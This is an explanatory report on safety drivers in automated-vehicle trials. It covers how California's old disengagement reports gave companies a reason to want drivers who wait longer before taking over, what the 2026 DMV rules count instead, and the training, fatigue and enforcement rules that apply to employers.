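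Sarah Ahmad, who had driven private-hire cars for Grab, found letting go of the steering wheel the hardest part. Her trainers told her to keep her hands off it and on her lap, but her natural reaction was to hold on. She said the work demanded more alertness than driving because she didn't know whether the car was going to stop or move, for example suddenly to the right. Argo AI's drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, ready for such a swerve. CNA doesn't explain why Grab's rule is different, but the rule may be meant to prevent accidental takeovers.

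Some passengers, seeing that Ahmad's hands were empty, told her that her job was simple and that she could sleep. Sherman Seng, ComfortDelGro's driver, said his passengers often thought he just sat there and did nothing. A driver who wanted to impress such passengers might hesitate to take over, because it would show that the car had failed. Another might take over sooner to prove that the job was real. Ahmad and Seng did not describe doing either.

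Ahmad described one takeover. A traffic marshal was waving the car past some roadworks, but it couldn't interpret the gesture and didn't move, so she drove it through. She had also reported that the car braked too harshly at red lights. The developers made it approach them more slowly, which gives passengers a smoother ride without anyone having to take over at every light.

### Reasons to leave the automation on

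A demonstration could discourage takeovers, because sponsors want to show a vehicle that drives itself. The Didcot interviews contain slight evidence of this. The trainer said, "we like it to be in autonomous as much as possible", though he added that safety came first. He also encouraged the drivers to relax and override the bus less often during the first tense circuits. One driver hinted that he knew more automated driving would produce more data.

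The drivers began to wait longer before taking over. By the end of the first service, one would let the bus drift until it started crossing the white line. On the second service, a driver didn't take over immediately when the bus mounted a kerb at a roundabout, because "it usually corrects itself". Growing trust in the bus explains this at least as well as any wish to make the trial look good. None of the drivers said that anyone had criticised them for taking over, and the operators reported no safety incidents or near misses.

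The timetable seems to have encouraged drivers at Didcot to take over, since they could make better progress than the cautious automated bus. It might have the opposite effect where drivers have to stop and restart the system before it will drive itself again, because running late would then give them a reason to leave it on.

Bus companies could measure these effects with records many already keep. For each stretch of road, they could compare how often drivers take over when the bus is full or empty, late or on time, and with or without invited guests aboard. If drivers took over less often when sponsors or journalists were riding, with similar traffic and passenger numbers, that would be good evidence that the demonstration was making them wait longer to take over.

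## What regulators count and what standards require of employers

California required companies testing automated cars to report many of their takeovers, or disengagements, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports every year. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gave a simple score, and a higher score looked like better software. But a company could also raise its score by having its safety drivers wait longer before taking over.

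In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that replace these reports with a narrower count. The new count is fairer to cautious drivers, though companies still have some reason to prefer drivers who wait longer before taking over. The rules also set requirements for how employers select and train safety drivers, but they do not limit how long employers may ask drivers to wait before taking over.

### What counted as a disengagement

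The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered disengagements when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control". Switching the system off at the end of a test did not count. Each year, companies had to report where the disengagements happened, what caused them, and whether the software, the driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated them. They also had to report each vehicle's automated miles.

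California's disengagement reports covered only tests of systems at SAE Level 3 or above on the state's public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release for the last set of annual figures. Once a company had a permit to deploy its vehicles, it did not have to report disengagements in its deployed service.

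The rule left companies to judge which takeovers safety had required. If a driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, one company might report it, while another might decide that the car would have coped and leave it out. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) for the new rules says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That description is much broader than the legal text, and Google had openly left out thousands of routine disengagements.

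Companies also gave very different amounts of detail about their disengagements. In the 2018 reports, according to Automotive Fleet, Waymo gave causes such as unwanted manoeuvres and problems detecting objects, while Apple used phrases like "manual takeover" and "controls". Apple averaged 1.1 miles per disengagement, but its descriptions were too vague for readers to tell whether its cars were very bad, its drivers very cautious or its reporting unusually thorough.

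### Two fleets with the same software

Suppose two companies run identical software on identical roads. One company's drivers take over when the chance of harm reaches 1%, and the other's when it reaches 9%. Assume the drivers judge the danger accurately and the danger builds gradually, so every situation that would end in harm passes through 1% and then 9%.

Let M be the miles driven, H the number of situations that would end in harm without a takeover, θ the takeover threshold and N the number of takeovers. Each takeover happens when the chance of harm is θ, so on average θ × N = H. The company's score is therefore

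M / N = θ × (M / H).

The public wants to know M / H, the distance the software drives between dangerous failures. But the score is M / H multiplied by θ, which depends on the drivers and their instructions.

| | Cautious fleet | Patient fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover threshold | 1% | 9% |
| Miles driven | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Situations that would end in harm without a takeover | 9 | 9 |
| Takeovers | 900 | 100 |
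| Miles per takeover | 100 | 900 |

The fleet whose drivers wait before taking over looks nine times as good as the one whose drivers take over early. The second company could match that score by telling its drivers to wait, which would take one meeting. If it kept its instructions the same, it would have to make dangerous failures nine times as rare, which could take years of engineering.

The patient fleet is also more dangerous. In the earlier stopped-van example, raising the threshold from 1% to 9% delayed the takeover by about a second. If that delay is too long in even one of the nine dangerous situations, the patient fleet has a crash that the cautious fleet avoids, yet its score is still far better. The crash would appear only in a separate collision report.

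The figures are invented, and the effect in real reports was probably smaller. Some dangers appear so suddenly that a patient driver and a cautious one would react at the same moment. A driver's threshold also matters much less when the system signals the driver to take over. Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, listed 272 failures that the technology had detected and 69 disengagements that drivers had chosen for safety, according to Automotive Fleet. Without those 69, the score would have been only a quarter higher.

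Other companies could have improved their scores more by waiting. Humans initiated three-quarters of the disengagements in the American analysis that de Winter and colleagues cite. Without those takeovers, the overall score would have been four times as high.

### How people used the figures

The DMV said its reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people used them to compare companies with one another and to compare each company's results with its earlier ones.

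In its first report, Google said that the distance between disengagements requiring immediate manual control had risen from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later, according to a passage quoted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The technology itself had detected most of the failures, so drivers waiting longer to take over are unlikely to explain the nearly sevenfold rise. Better software is a more plausible explanation, although easier routes would have helped too.

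Ten years later, Consumer Watchdog used the same measure to warn about Nuro, a developer working with Uber on a new robotaxi service. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which the group called a sharp decline. Performance may have declined sharply, but Nuro would have produced the same fall by lowering its drivers' threshold for taking over from about 3.2% to 1%, or by moving its tests to harder roads, and a company preparing a new service might sensibly do both.

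Developers complained that the disengagement reports did not accurately measure technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), which draws on a Reuters report. Developers had an obvious interest in avoiding unflattering numbers, but outsiders had similar doubts. The blog post *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (brad, 2019) argues that the state was pushing companies to do things that may be unsafe to meet a useless metric. Its author admitted in a comment under the post that a better metric was very hard to find, because companies will always develop to the test. *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (Hawkins) treats the reports as a reminder that the public has little else by which to judge the technology.

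That is a fair reason to publish some figure. A company whose drivers take over every mile is probably not ready to remove them, however cautious they are. The figure is much less useful for ranking two companies at 600 and 2,000 miles per takeover, because different instructions to drivers could easily account for the gap.

Counting disengagements also gives a good takeover the same weight as a bad one. DEKRA's *Many Causes for Disengagement from Highly Automated Driving* summarises an analysis of 770 disengagements and 124 accidents. The analysis found that disengaging does not generally lead to an accident in itself, but that factors related to the driver's decisions made a disengagement with an accident more likely. Waymo's collision in Mountain View is an example of such a disengagement.

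### Whether the count made drivers wait

It is much easier to show that the reports gave companies a reason to want patient drivers than to show that any driver waited because of them. Reported disengagements could fall because the software improved, the roads were easier, drivers waited longer before taking over, or office staff became stricter about what to report. A decline alone therefore doesn't show that drivers waited longer.

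The evidence from inside companies is indirect. Uber set internal targets for miles per intervention, but a company might set such targets even without public reporting. Some companies in China, outside California's system, also asked drivers to wait longer before taking over, so a company can evidently want this solely to help its engineers.

A company could use California's 2026 rule change to test whether the old disengagement reports led drivers to delay taking over. It could compare takeovers before and after the change, on the same routes and with the same software, and measure how much time the driver had left at each one. Its tests in other states could serve as a control, because California never counted those disengagements. If drivers in California began to take over earlier and drivers elsewhere did not, the reports had probably been causing delays. If nothing changed, either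 managers had not pressed drivers to avoid disengagements or they were still doing so for other reasons.

### What California counts now

The California DMV opened its proposed rules for comment in April 2025 and revised them twice over the following winter. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April 2026. Monthly reporting began on 26 August, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The last annual disengagement reports end in November 2025, so takeovers from the nearly nine months before monthly reporting began may never appear in a public report.

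Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The rule defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". The company must report such a takeover even if its engineers replay it in simulation and find that no crash would have followed.

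The industry had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more relevant to safety. The California DMV agreed and said the new data should reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". Companies benefit from having fewer incidents to report, but their argument was sound. A takeover made out of caution, when nothing is wrong with the car, no longer counts against the company, so the company has less reason to discourage it.

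The incentive to wait remains, because a failure counts only if the driver takes over. In the example of the two fleets, if engineers found a system failure behind 50 of the 900 situations that reached the 1% threshold, the cautious company would report all 50, because its drivers took over each time. If the car recovered by itself in 30 of them before the danger reached 9%, the patient company would report only 20. The cautious company's count would then be two and a half times the patient company's, down from nine times.

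What companies report also depends on what they call a malfunction. In Tempe, Uber's software delayed braking because Uber had designed it to. An engineer could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, even though the car failed to do its part of the driving. The words "degraded or inhibited" suggest a broad reading, but the DMV will learn how broadly companies read them only if it checks some of the takeovers they leave out of their monthly reports.

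The new rule also no longer requires companies to state who initiated a disengagement, so readers can't separate failures that triggered a system alert from those the driver had to notice. The old reports gave some idea of how common the second kind was.

### Counts that reward an early takeover

Some of the other new reporting requirements give companies a reason to want earlier takeovers. Companies must report hard braking by the automated driving system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed. The company must also report what the system identified as the reason for braking, and may answer that it had recognised no object.

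Such a record could help Zoox's drivers, who complained that the cars braked violently for things that weren't there. It would show how often this happens, at least on faster roads, without relying on injury claims. But an event isn't counted if the driver takes over before the car brakes, as the Didcot drivers did for their passengers' sake. A company that wants few braking events on its record may therefore encourage its drivers to take over early.

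Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to a company when its car breaks a traffic rule in automated mode, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. A driver who takes over before the car runs a red light spares the company a notice. The rules also require companies to report collisions, so a takeover that prevents a crash spares the company a report.

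These counts are probably better than a single score because improving one can worsen another. A company that told its drivers to wait before taking over would report fewer system failures but risk more hard braking, violations and collisions. It could still choose to do this if people paid more attention to the failures than to the other counts.

The count matters most when a company wants to remove its safety drivers, because their takeovers are part of the evidence on whether the cars still need them. To apply for a permit to test with nobody at the wheel, the developer of an ordinary car must have completed 50,000 automated miles with a driver and must report the previous year's system failures to the California DMV. In April 2025, 31 manufacturers were testing with drivers and six had permission to test without them, according to the DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), so many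 companies may still face this step.

While the rules were in draft, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the DMV for stricter ones that would state what rates of collisions, disengagements or traffic violations amount to an unreasonable risk (SFCTA, 2024). The request is understandable, because it is hard to hold a company to an unwritten standard. But a limit on disengagements would have made the old incentive much worse. If the limit had been one per 500 miles, the patient fleet in the example would have passed and the cautious fleet would have failed, even though both used the same software.

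The adopted rules set no such rate but require each company to submit a description of its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its testing poses no unreasonable risk. The California DMV says no single safety standard covers all of automated driving, so it asks companies to explain which standards and methods they applied.

### What employers owe their drivers

The rules are binding. Each safety driver needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. The employer must provide training that includes instruction at the wheel from an experienced driver, practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and teaching suited to the driver's experience and the system's maturity. It must also send the DMV an outline of the course and report any important change within ten business days.

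This is more than some of the Chinese drivers received. But the rules do not specifically require a briefing after each software update, which those drivers needed most. They do require the driver to know the system's limitations, and a driver who hasn't been told what an overnight update changed arguably doesn't.

The requirements are thinner once the driver is on the road:

| Specific requirement | Safety driver in a car | Safety driver in a heavy truck | Remote driver |
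|---|---|---|---|
| Training outline sent to the DMV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on working hours | No | Yes | Heavy trucks only |
| Drug and alcohol testing programme | No | Yes | Heavy trucks only |
| Description of fatigue risks and how to reduce them | No | No | Yes |
| Second person in the crew | No | No | No |
| Monitoring of the driver's attention | No | No | No |
| Limit on how long the driver may wait | No | No | No |

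A heavy truck here means one rated at 10,001 pounds or more. Its driver is covered by the hours rules for commercial vehicles, which exist because tired truck drivers cause fatal crashes. Oddly, a company must explain how it will prevent fatigue in a remote driver but not in the person supervising an unproven car, even though Google employees fell asleep doing that job.

A careful company can fill these gaps itself. Its safety case must cover how it manages operational risks, and could easily include breaks and cameras. Waymo's fatigue framework, for example, covers much more than the state requires. But a company trying to save money could run long shifts with one person in each car and still satisfy the specific rules on safety drivers.

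Industry guidance goes further in places but isn't binding by itself. AVSC recommends two-person crews, which California does not require at any stage of testing. But the California DMV says that the required contents of a safety case reflect AVSC's best practices, and companies must address those contents in line with relevant standards. An official reviewing an application could therefore ask why a company with an early prototype plans to send its drivers out alone. The company would have to give a reason, but wouldn't have to follow AVSC's advice.

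### Legal responsibility

California requires every testing company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages for injuries, deaths or damage to property. This protects people hit by a test car better than a claim against a driver who earns an ordinary wage, though the driver may still share the blame.

The driver must also obey traffic law in automated mode, except when safety requires otherwise. Police send notices of the car's violations to the company, which is more lenient on drivers than the licence-point penalties that Chu and colleagues described in China. However, the testing rules don't exempt a driver who let the car break the law from penalties.

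The rules also do not protect a driver whose employer objects to a takeover. They bar a company from employing a driver who cannot take control at once, but nothing in the duties for safety drivers stops it from reprimanding one who it thinks does so too often. A rule against such reprimands would be easy to write but harder to enforce, because a manager could still give that driver the worst shifts.

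### How long a company may tell its drivers to wait

The revised wording slightly broadens the driver's duty. Drivers previously had to be able to take control in the event of a technology failure "or other emergency", according to the deleted text shown in the California DMV's draft *Express Terms* (2026). The adopted rule requires them to supervise the car and drive it "as needed". Uber's rule of waiting until a collision was imminent fits the old wording better.

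"As needed" still lets the developer decide when the driver needs to take over. A company can't properly tell its drivers to let the car run a red light, because they have to obey traffic law. But a car can drive towards a stopped van for several seconds without breaking any rule, and telling the driver to wait during those seconds appears to be permitted unless the DMV considers the risk unreasonable.

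The DMV would first have to learn that a company was telling drivers to delay takeovers. A company that teaches this in class might have to mention it in the course outline. The outline would not show a manager's spoken request to give the software more of a chance, or a bonus for miles driven without a takeover.

There can also be disputes over whether the rules apply. The old definition covered test vehicles with technology capable of Level 3 or higher. The new one adds vehicles that a company has "designed with the goal" of reaching those levels, and lets the DMV consider demonstrations and media reports when deciding whether a vehicle qualifies. This could matter for Tesla, which tells owners to supervise FSD but also runs robotaxis without drivers. The new definition doesn't settle whether Project Rodeo's drivers would count as safety drivers, and the rules would not apply to the project's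 Houston tests either way.

### Enforcement

The DMV can now respond to a problem without stopping a whole test programme. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle under certain conditions. It could presumably use this last power to require a second person in the car after several late takeovers, although it doesn't require one at the start.

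For more serious problems, it can suspend or revoke a permit, normally after 15 days' notice but immediately if the hazard is imminent. The grounds include any act or omission by the company's employees, agents or contractors that creates an unreasonable risk. Waymo could therefore be held responsible for a dangerous instruction even if Transdev gave it.

Some of these powers are new, and the best-known action over a safety driver's failure is still Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests, which Uber had already stopped. To act before a crash, regulators need information from inside the car. The DMV can now ask a company about an incident based on a credible report from the public or a publicly accessible platform, so a safety driver who thinks the instructions are dangerous could prompt an inquiry by describing one near miss.
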